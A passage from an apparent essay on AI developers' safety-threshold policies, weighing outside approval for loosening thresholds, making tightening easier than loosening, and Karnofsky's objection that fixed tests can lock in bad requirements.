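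Requiring outside approval to loosen a threshold would do the most to solve time inconsistency, because the developer could no longer change its commitment alone. Anthropic already requires its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust to approve a risk report when the decision to proceed relies partly on how little risk its models add. It could require similar approval from people outside the company before loosening a threshold.

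Finding suitable reviewers is hard because they need access to commercial secrets, and Karnofsky points out that many Anthropic employees have friends in AI safety organisations and may become major donors to them. METR's assessment of research at Anthropic shows one way to handle the secrets. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR could disclose that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended significantly on it, so readers could at least tell how much they were taking on trust. METR also found that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so qualified reviewers might sometimes disagree about whether to give approval.

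A company could also make it easier to tighten a threshold than to loosen it. A stricter rule would take effect at once, while a looser one would apply only to models whose training had not yet begun, so the company would know less about which of its models would benefit. However, a threshold set too strictly by mistake would stay in place longer. Companies might also hesitate to try a strict rule if they expected it to be hard to undo, which is close to Karnofsky's complaint about how people treated the first policies. One remedy is for a company to adopt a strict rule for a fixed period, after which it lapses unless the company renews it.

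### Do fixed thresholds lock in bad tests?

Karnofsky would object that rules like these protect bad requirements as well as good ones. He worries that Anthropic's old security standard led the company to focus on a few measures against the theft of model weights, perhaps instead of making many ordinary improvements. He also thinks that staff who find a requirement unreasonable tend to follow its wording but neglect its purpose. The field changes so quickly that a threshold written two years ago may describe a danger that experts now understand differently.

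This is a strong objection to freezing a test, but a much weaker one to keeping the definition of the danger fixed while the tests improve. Its strength also depends on what the test triggers. If an outdated biology quiz wrongly leads a developer to keep a safeguard that costs 1, the mistake is small compared with a possible loss of 50. If the same quiz forces a pause of several years, the mistake is very expensive, and the developer will look for a way around the rule. Inexpensive safeguards can therefore have rigid triggers, but a decision to pause needs more room for judgement, and the developer that would bear the cost shouldn't be the only one to exercise it.

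Descriptions of the danger can be wrong too. In 2024, Anthropic concluded that the level of self-replication it had first chosen as a threshold did not call for ASL-3 safeguards, and a developer must be able to correct such a mistake. The rules above would slow a correction but still allow it. Under them, Anthropic could still have rewritten its policy in February 2026, but it would have had to convince someone outside the company first, and the old thresholds would have continued to apply to any model it was already training.
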